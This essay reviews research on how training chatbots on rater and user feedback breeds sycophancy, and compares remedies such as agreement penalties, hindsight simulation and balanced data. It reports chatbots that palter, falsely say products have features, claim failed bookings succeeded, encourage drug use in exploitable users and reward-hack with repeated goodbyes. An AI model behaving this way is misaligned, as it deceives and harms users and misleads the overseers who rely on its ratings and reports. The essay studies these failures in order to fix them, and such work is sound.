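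The paper proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Errors such as a false date or a leaked password are discrete, and a rater can check each one separately. Each prohibition rules out some bad answers, and later prohibitions never readmit them, so a long enough list should leave mostly acceptable answers. The argument draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of examples can prove it.

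The argument is right that a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, but its stronger conclusion conflicts with the evidence. In Shapira and colleagues' test, 60% to 70% of prompts had no tilt towards agreement, and where the tilt was against agreement, optimisation made answers less sycophantic. Public reward models may learn from more than human comparisons, but Community Alignment consists of human choices. Its annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer for several kinds of doubtful claim. Comparisons don't guarantee less sycophancy, but they can discourage it when raters recognise and choose the better answer.

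Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Quan Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, and credits Anthropic's use of written principles. But Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 best resisted users' suggested answers. Other support comes from mathematics, where a program can identify wrong answers, but no such program exists for judging how much praise a poem deserves or whether the teacher wronged a sister.

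The paper accepts that this treatment may not work for tone, creativity and helpfulness. It proposes prohibitions for facts, logic and safety, and comparisons for the rest. This is close to the earlier suggestion that a specialist should discard false answers before requesters vote to rank the others. It seems sensible for the same reasons, though it still depends on raters noticing the errors.

### Penalising agreement

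The most direct repair is to subtract points when an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(kr) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the dividend example, m₁/m₀ is e, so the penalty is ½ × 1 = 0.5. This cancels the reward gap and brings agreement back down from 54% to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, so the penalty preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned from raters.

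This penalty only keeps the problem from getting worse. The model still endorses the false claim 30% of the time, as it did before training, and a lab that wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that reveal a false belief. They did not test this, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar agreement signal during best-of-N selection.

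The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to tell that the user's belief is false. The detector could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's activations. Any of these will make mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training. A model penalised for saying "You're right, the dividend is safe" could learn to say "The company has paid shareholders for decades" and leave out the cuts. A detector that looks for explicit agreement would miss this, and the teacher would still believe the dividend is safe.

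### Hiding the user's opinion

A lab could also remove the user's opinion before raters see the prompt. Suppose the teacher writes, "I'm sure this dividend is safe. How has it done over the past ten years?" Raters see only the question, so they have no opinion to defer to. The reward model then scores each answer as a reply to the question alone, even when the policy has seen the whole message.

This removes politeness as a motive but doesn't help when raters share the user's false belief, which is the concern behind the author-coupling conjecture. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had no stake in the false beliefs, yet they still chose some convincing false answers. An answer that begins "You're right to feel confident" also reveals the user's opinion to the rater.

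Hiding the user's opinions from raters seems most promising for preventing undeserved praise. Raters could judge comments on a poem without knowing that the user wrote it, since the poem's quality doesn't depend on who is asking. The method works badly when users ask about their own conduct in a quarrel, because the chatbot has to assess their account of it. It can also hide the part of an answer the user most needs, if the best answer explains where their reasoning went wrong.

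Giving raters more context about the user can work against this goal. A lab can reduce the conflict by keeping facts about the user's situation and removing the user's beliefs about the answer, so that raters would see the size of the teacher's pension but not the teacher's confidence in the company. User context given to the policy needs similar care. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question.

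### Better examples and better labels

Synthetic data can teach a model the right behaviour without asking raters to reward it. Engineers take questions with known answers, add invented opinions and train the model to give the correct answer regardless of the opinion. Sharma and colleagues list this among the possible remedies and credit a 2023 proposal by Wei and colleagues. The method is inexpensive and avoids raters' biases altogether, but it requires questions with known answers. It can teach a model to give the correct date or sum when a user disagrees, but there is less reason to expect it to teach honest criticism of a novel.

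The invented users also have to be right about half the time. If they are always wrong, the model can get a perfect score by contradicting everyone.

Ordinary preference data can have the reverse imbalance. Suppose users are right in 90% of a dataset's prompts, and raters choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. These raters do their job reasonably well in both cases. But a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones sees agreement win

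$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of the time, and rewards it by 0.66 everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims and reweighting the data before training. With equal numbers of each, agreement in this example would win half the time and earn no reward of its own. The reward model would then have to learn which claims are true in order to predict the labels any better.

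Labs can also give raters better corrections to choose from. Claude 2's reward model nearly always rejected bare corrections but usually accepted ones with an explanation. If raters compare warm agreement with a curt "That's false", the reward model may learn to give corrections low scores when the raters only disliked the curtness. A fairer comparison would pair the agreeing answer with a correction that acknowledges the teacher's wish for steady income, gives the dates of the cuts and suggests what to check next.

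When judging replies about a user's conduct, raters could check whether the reply mentions the other person or considers that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to do either. Raters can check this without deciding who was right in the quarrel between the teacher and the sister. Because this criterion may reward a token mention, the guideline should have raters judge whether the other person's likely view affects the advice.

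AI judges also need carefully chosen criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophancy and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and compared it with versions trained on rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The increase is modest and came from values selected for their potential to encourage sycophancy, but it shows that a well-meant instruction to be supportive can make a model worse at correcting people.

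All four repairs are easiest to apply to false claims. This is how they compare:

| Repair | Praise and conduct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Hard to apply without a standard of merit | The model may learn to evade the detector |
| Hiding the user's opinion | Useful for praise, poor for conduct | Raters may share the false belief |
| Synthetic data | Little help without an answer key | Unbalanced examples teach contradiction |
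| Better comparisons and labels | Useful for both | Needs informed raters and careful auditing |

The repair in the last row applies most widely and addresses the source of the reward gap. Penalties and synthetic data are worth adding for factual questions, where a lab can check the result. This ranking is based mostly on how each repair should work, because the studies tested the repairs separately or not at all.

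### The risk of a contrarian model

A model that learns to avoid agreement may start to contradict people who are right. Suppose a lab can detect agreement but can't tell true claims from false ones, so it applies the penalty to agreement with both. Before training, the model agrees with 30% of false claims and 90% of true ones. As before, agreement earns 0.5 extra from the reward model and k = 2.

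| Penalty | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 55% |

If four out of five claims are true, the model responds correctly about 86% of the time with either no penalty or a penalty of 0.5. With a penalty of 1.5, this drops to 63%, although a test using only false claims would show a large improvement. The penalty helps only to the extent that the lab can apply it specifically to false beliefs.

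Users may not accept a contrarian model either. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The same research found that one-sided facts were the main reason sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed them. A chatbot might therefore keep much of its appeal by acknowledging the teacher's worry about money while giving the full dividend record. A rater guideline could treat acknowledging feelings and giving complete facts as separate criteria, so that raters don't mistake coldness for honesty.

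Tests for sycophancy should include cases where the user is right. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a useful starting point, in which researchers ask each question with and without a user's wrong belief and subtract the error rate without the belief from the error rate with it. This separates the effect of the user's opinion from errors the model would make anyway. However, a model that rejects everything users believe would easily pass. Asking each question a third time, with a correct belief attached, would detect this.

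## Choosing when to ask: first impressions or later consequences

Even raters who check facts and resist flattery judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. The retired teacher will find out in the spring whether the utility company has cut its dividend again, but the rater has to choose on the day the answers arrive. An immediate rating is therefore partly a forecast of how the advice will turn out. The answer can influence that forecast, because the rater may know little about the company beyond the answer's cheerful description of it. The same is true of a thumbs-up in a live chat product.

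### How an answer can raise its own rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two quantities. The **foresight value** of an answer is the benefit a person expects after reading it. The **hindsight value** is the average benefit that a simulator of the world predicts when its input leaves the conversation out. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid \text{answer})}\,[\,U(s,a)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[\,U(s,a)\,]$$

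where s is the state of the world (such as whether the company can afford its dividend), a is what the user does after reading the answer, and U is the resulting benefit, added up over time. The person's belief about the world is b, which depends on the answer. The simulator's belief is W, which doesn't. An answer can change its hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

Suppose buying the shares is worth 1 to the teacher if the dividend holds and −2 if the company cuts it, while not buying is worth 0. The true chance of a cut is 50%, so buying is worth −0.5 on average. A rater who has read the cheerful answer puts the chance at 10%, which makes buying look worth 0.7. The careful answer leads the teacher not to buy, which looks worth 0, so the rater prefers the cheerful answer. The model can raise the foresight value further, to 1, by convincing the rater that there is no risk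 of a cut.

RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) replaces the rater's forecast with a simulated outcome. The simulator samples a future for the company independently of both answers, and the rater sees the result before judging. If half of those futures contain a cut, the careful answer gets the higher rating on average. If a poor simulator put the chance of a cut at 30%, buying would be worth +0.1 on average and the cheerful answer would be rated higher, so the method can still reward bad advice. But making the answer more enthusiastic no longer raises its rating, because the wording doesn't change the simulated value of buying.

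Liang and colleagues conclude that the model has no incentive to distort the predictions behind its ratings. That seems right, with two qualifications. The model can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. The rater also knows both what the chatbot said and what happened, so an answer could prepare the rater to excuse a bad result, for instance by describing dividend cuts as a sign of prudent management.

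### The shopping experiment

The main test of RLHS was a simulated shop. Each scenario offered three products of one kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a list of the features, but some were left unspecified. The shopper saw at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot about the rest.

The researchers scored each shopper's decision with a simple rule. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the two dearer models have it:

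| Decision | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys the $1,000 model, without 8K | −1 |
| Buys the $1,500 model, with 8K | 1 |
| Buys the $1,850 model, with 8K | 0.81 |

A purchase that meets the requirement gets a score equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Here, the most expensive model scores 1,500/1,850.

No people supplied the training labels. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper, decided what to buy and said which of two chatbot services it preferred. In ordinary training it gave this preference right after the decision, and in hindsight training it first learned how the purchase had turned out. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train each of two small chatbots, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the smaller one after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from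 −1 to 1:

| Training labels | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70-billion model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no decision can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked what they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. A much weaker simulator still removed most of the harm (bottom row), which supports the argument about incentives. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice followed the same pattern.

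Liang and colleagues then tested the 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
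|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (wanted to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

A lab that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots. For the ordinary chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well users' decisions served them. The average utility and its spread imply that at least 47% of that chatbot's users bought an item that failed their requirement.

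The experiment has considerable limits. The "ordinary" chatbot learned from simulated ratings, so the results don't show that training on human ratings would have made it mislead people as badly. The models were small even for 2025. Participants played shoppers with a fixed requirement and didn't spend their own money. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also much easier to check than whether advice about a career or a marriage is right. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so if a chatbot wrongly put someone off a good product, the utility score would have reflected the mistake but the hindsight rating would not.

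The "later consequence" was also information the chatbot had from the start, not something participants learned by living with a television for a year. The experiment is therefore better evidence about giving raters missing information than about waiting. For questions like these, a lab could skip the simulation and show raters the product's specifications before they choose.

### True statements that mislead

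Every statement in the teacher's cheerful answer may be true. The company is a household name, and its revenue did grow last year. Using selected truths to create a false impression is called paltering, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately can easily miss it.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked for paltering and outright false claims in the chatbots from the shopping experiment. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the shopper wanted and counted how often it said the product had that feature:

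| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training seems to have left these beliefs largely intact but made the chatbot less likely to reflect them in what it told shoppers. Better knowledge would not have fixed this problem, since the model already had the facts.

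Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression, it was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the shopper's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the drop associated with unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 and 0.53). These are only associations, because the misleading answers were not randomly assigned. Paltering increased much more in the shop where the chatbots had trained (57.8%) than in a test of 100 other assistant roles (7.9%) or on political questions (4.1%).

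The researchers used an AI judge to label the answers at scale and checked its labels against people's. The people barely agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance), but when at least 80% of them did agree, the judge's label always matched theirs. Raters applying a guideline that forbids paltering would probably disagree in the same way. Outcome labels avoid this problem, because a shopper who needed 8K can report not getting it without deciding whether the chatbot lied, paltered or rambled.

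### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

Some consequences arrive within minutes. A user who asks for help with an article may discover three messages later that the draft has the wrong tone. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. For a reply m, a conversation so far h and a user's goal g, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\big[\,R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

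where f is a possible continuation of the conversation and R* scores the whole exchange. The score adds up success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text and an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Because real people can't replay a conversation from the same point several times, GPT-4o-mini played the user and followed a hidden goal.

In one example, a simulated user asked for code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote a complete program that also removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the finished-looking program, but the conversation-level reward was higher for the question, because the user's reply led to a correct program.

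Wu and colleagues tested looking one, two and three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally worked better, but they chose two turns as a compromise between performance and computation. Scoring a single reply with three simulated continuations of two turns each takes 12 extra messages.

The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, got 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems right in conversation, compared with 12.5% for an untrained model instructed to ask questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also learned to ask too much, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

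In a study with 201 paid participants writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model and people spent 10.4% less time. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". These are good results, but they come from ratings at the end of the session, and nobody checked whether a personal statement got its writer into college. Training also rewards interactivity directly, which could lead a chatbot to prolong a conversation after it has served its purpose, though the length penalty discourages this.

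### Following up with people who took advice

A UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), followed people for longer. In it, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

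Of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had. The consequences of an answer matter because most of these users reported acting on the advice.

People who discussed a problem with the chatbot ended up with no better wellbeing than the hobby group. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse (by 0.09 on the study's combined scale). At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved later wellbeing, though not beyond the hobby group's.

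This doesn't show the advice was useless. The study had no group without a chatbot, and one conversation may help with a sore back or a difficult manager without changing a broad measure of wellbeing. The researchers also screened out potentially harmful replies, and participants reported their own behaviour.

The trial does show a risk of training on hindsight ratings. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice made them feel, people who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who hadn't. This gap doesn't show that the advice was good, because it was just as large in the hobby group (0.98 points, against 1.00). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better anyway, or that some participants say what they think researchers want to hear. A lab that trained on these ratings would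 reward the chatbot for its users' motivation.

### Asking again after the event

Researchers have started to collect delayed ratings during ordinary use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer and then checks for a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. When one arrives, the extension displays the old conversation and collects a new rating.

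Over two weeks, eight people produced 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in a pair about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell between the first and second rating in 32 pairs and rose in 8. Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

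This fits the idea that first impressions are too favourable, but the statistics are weak. Only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and with five ratings tested, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time if the tests were independent. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. A related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the answer. The questions may also have changed people's opinions, since one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more suspicious of the chatbot's praise.

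The method is affordable, though. Participants earned $40 to $100 each, which comes to $4.50 to $11.30 per pair of ratings, about the same as an expensive ordinary label. Privacy may be the larger problem. The extension reads emails in the browser to find a match and asks permission before sharing any browsing history from the time in between. Few users of a commercial chatbot would welcome a company reading their email to find out how its advice turned out.

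### Crediting one answer with an outcome

By the time users see an outcome, the chatbot's answer is one of many causes. One participant in the browser study followed part of a travel plan, changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. If the trip went badly, it would be hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

Luck is the easier part of this problem. Suppose a lab gives the careful or the cheerful answer at random to many people in the teacher's position. A year later, 60% of those given the careful answer have a steady income, compared with 50% of those given the cheerful one. If people from the two groups are paired at random, only the person given the careful answer has a steady income in 30% of pairs, and only the other person does in 20%. Excluding ties, the careful answer therefore wins 60% of pairs, and the reward model learns a score difference of 0.41 in its favour. Two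 in five of these labels are "wrong", but more data still brings the estimate closer to the truth, whereas more data from the raters, who preferred the cheerful answer 70–30, only confirmed the mistake.

This depends on random assignment. If anxious people get the careful answer more often because they ask more anxious questions, their outcomes will differ for reasons unrelated to the advice. The gap between followers and non-followers in the wellbeing trial is a real example of this bias, and collecting more data does not remove it.

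A simulation can also remove luck. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes AI agents that manage a simulated business. The researchers restore the business to a particular morning and let the agent continue from there four times with the same random events, so any difference in profit comes from its decisions. Success can still be too rare to learn from. One model beat the reference run only 4.2% of the time. If attempts are independent, 84% of groups of four at that rate contain no success, so training has no successful attempt to favor. A newer model with more detailed instructions succeeded 37.5% of the time, which lowers the share of groups without a success to 15%.

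### People who defend their choices

Hindsight ratings are also biased. Someone who has put savings into shares has a reason to believe it was a good idea. If half of the buyers lose their dividend but 40% of those say they are happy anyway, and everyone who kept the dividend is satisfied, 70% of buyers will report satisfaction even though the advice failed half of them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) counts sunk costs, the tendency to stick with something because one has already invested in it, among the well-evidenced biases.

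Ratings collected after the consequences are known can also suffer from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. A user may blame good investment advice for losses in a crash, or approve of poor but cheerful advice because of a lucky dividend. These errors partly cancel out with many users and random assignment, but a label based on one person's rating can easily reward a lucky gamble.

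Specific questions should reduce both problems. "Did the dividend arrive in March?" leaves less room for pride than "Are you glad you bought the shares?" Asking whether to keep or return an item, as in the shopping study, is also useful because the rater makes a decision about the product rather than grading their own judgement. Simulated outcomes can address outcome bias in particular. The rater could see a hundred possible futures, with the dividend cut in fifty of them, and judge the advice on the whole range.

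### Slow harms and changed wants

A follow-up can come too early to capture later consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight labels approach the ideal as the period they cover grows, because less of the total benefit remains unseen. Suppose each quarter counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A rating after one year then covers 34% of the total weight, and a rating after five years covers 88%. The one-year rating would miss a cut in the second year, but five years is too long to wait when training a chatbot.

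The effects of financial advice can take decades to appear, but the advice can be compared with an economic model's recommendations without waiting that long. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research which found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. It also found that AI adjusts spending poorly after a shock to income and lets portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. No user would notice that drift in a two-week survey. The comparison assumes that the economic model's recommendations suit the user, and the teacher with a sentimental attachment to the company might disagree with them.

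Some harms build up over many conversations, none of which seems harmful alone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. As the title indicates, the sycophantic version affected how people felt about dealing with other humans. A label on one answer can't capture this effect, however late it is collected. To measure it, a lab would have to give different groups different versions of the model for weeks and compare the groups, as this study did.

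The hardest case is a chatbot that changes what its users want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study in which an AI that sought a relationship with users made them feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than one that avoided it. The advantage faded with repetition and brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes people who seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People can evidently want something that doesn't benefit them, and a rating may reflect either the want or the benefit.

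The definition of hindsight value doesn't help here because it assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Suppose the teacher asked for a steady income, but a year of excited conversations about the market turned them into a keen day trader. They may give the chatbot the highest rating in hindsight, even though its advice failed by the aims they started with.

A lab could record users' aims before they get the advice, then have them judge the outcome against both those aims and their current ones. If the two judgments agree, the label is fairly reliable. If they differ, the change in aims might still be good, as when someone who wanted a quick diet plan comes to enjoy cooking. The lab could then ask whether the user would have welcomed the change at the outset if they had known how it would come about. This is the informed-preference test again, and some people will not have a clear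 answer.

### Choosing a method

The four ways of looking beyond a first impression differ more in their errors than in their aims.

| Method | Cost | Wait | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes | A few extra AI calls per label | None | The simulator misjudges the world or what the user would do |
| Simulated conversations | Many AI calls per reply | None | Simulated users behave unlike real ones, and the reward stops when the chat does |
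| Follow-up surveys | Roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings in the browser study, plus the tracking system | Days to weeks | Poor memory, pride, and missing replies from dissatisfied users |
| Measured results | Depends on access to records or tests | Minutes to years | Luck, other causes, and results that are easy to measure but matter less |

Measured results should take priority when they are available quickly. In a large medical study from the University of Oxford, people who used chatbots to work out what was wrong and what to do did no better than people who used traditional methods, although the models do very well on medical tests. The researchers could measure this without waiting for anyone to recover or asking whether people liked the advice.

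When outcomes take longer to appear, it makes sense to simulate many of them and check the simulator against a smaller number of real follow-ups. Suppose it predicts that 20% of users will regret following a certain kind of financial advice. A lab asks 400 of them six months later, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if most of them reply. If 40% regret it, the simulator underestimates regret for that kind of advice, and the lab should correct it before training on any more of its labels. Nobody has yet published a test of this combination on a large chatbot, and the browser study's 71 pairs are far too few for that check.

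## Using live users' reactions as a reward

Follow-up surveys reach few people, but a popular chatbot collects reactions all day, at almost no extra cost, from the people who wrote the prompts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that hired annotators who follow guidelines often don't share users' goals and values, so companies should also train models on what users respond to.

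The available signals differ in what they record and who gives them.

| Signal | What it records | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or annoyance, sometimes with a whole conversation | The few users who press a button |
| Choice between two answers in a chat product | Which answer the user likes more on first reading | Users to whom the company shows two answers |
| Arena vote | Which of two anonymous models the visitor prefers | People who visit a site to compare chatbots |
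| Rephrased or corrected request | That the first answer missed something, and sometimes what | Users who think another attempt is worthwhile |
| Copying | That the user has a use for the text | Mostly people who need the text elsewhere |
| Returning | Usefulness, habit or attachment | Anyone who comes back |
| Leaving | That the user was satisfied, gave up or ran out of time | Everyone, sooner or later |

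Users' follow-up messages carry the most detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that in 109 real conversations labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. But software has trouble detecting this feedback. GPT-4o-mini caught only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of those it flagged contained none.

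Some reactions also reward bad responses or penalize good ones. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with a jailbreak, and *WildReward* (2026) describes users complaining when a model correctly refused a sensitive request.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to the main account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

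The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in small A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test for. OpenAI sided with the users who liked the model and completed the launch on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

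OpenAI knew what the update contained, what its tests had found and why it launched, but was much less sure what had caused the sycophancy. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI post, said more directly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, so it is plausible but not established that this reward caused the sycophancy.

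The case is stronger evidence that user approval is a poor final check. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so they measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore have passed them.

Launch tests can push a model towards pleasing users even if the reward doesn't include their reactions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares a launch test to a step of reinforcement learning, because the company keeps a change only if the chosen metric improves. Suppose ten updates each have an even chance of making the model slightly more or less flattering, and users return more often to the more flattering version. A company that launches only the updates that raise retention will launch about five, and all of them will increase flattery.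 Real tests are noisier, and users also return to models that help them, so flattery would increase more slowly.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta ran the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to a reward for "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher.

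Researchers trained a reward model to predict heart reactions from users, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
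| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

The paper gives the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages aren't meaningful because Bradley-Terry scores can only be compared by their differences. If the scores are well calibrated and the largest drop, 0.25, applies evenly across prompts, annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it doesn't fit the paper's statement that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

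The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. In one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the larger weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

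The model's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each received. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. A reward model can therefore predict hearts almost perfectly and still score the retired teacher's cheerful answer above the careful one.

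### Harm aimed at a few users

Hired raters have one advantage over users as a source of reward. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. In contrast, a user's messages can reveal that this particular person will reward bad advice.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

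The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users exploitable by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else suitable advice.

A simple calculation shows why 2% of users is enough. Suppose every user rates a reply +1 or −1. Independent users reward honest advice, and the exploitable users reward encouragement.

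| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 1.00 |

Training favours the third policy as long as the model can tell the two groups apart. The average rating rises by only 0.04, which a company could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement. 98% of users have nothing to complain about. Giving a policy context about the user therefore helps only if each group gives higher ratings to responses that are good for that group.

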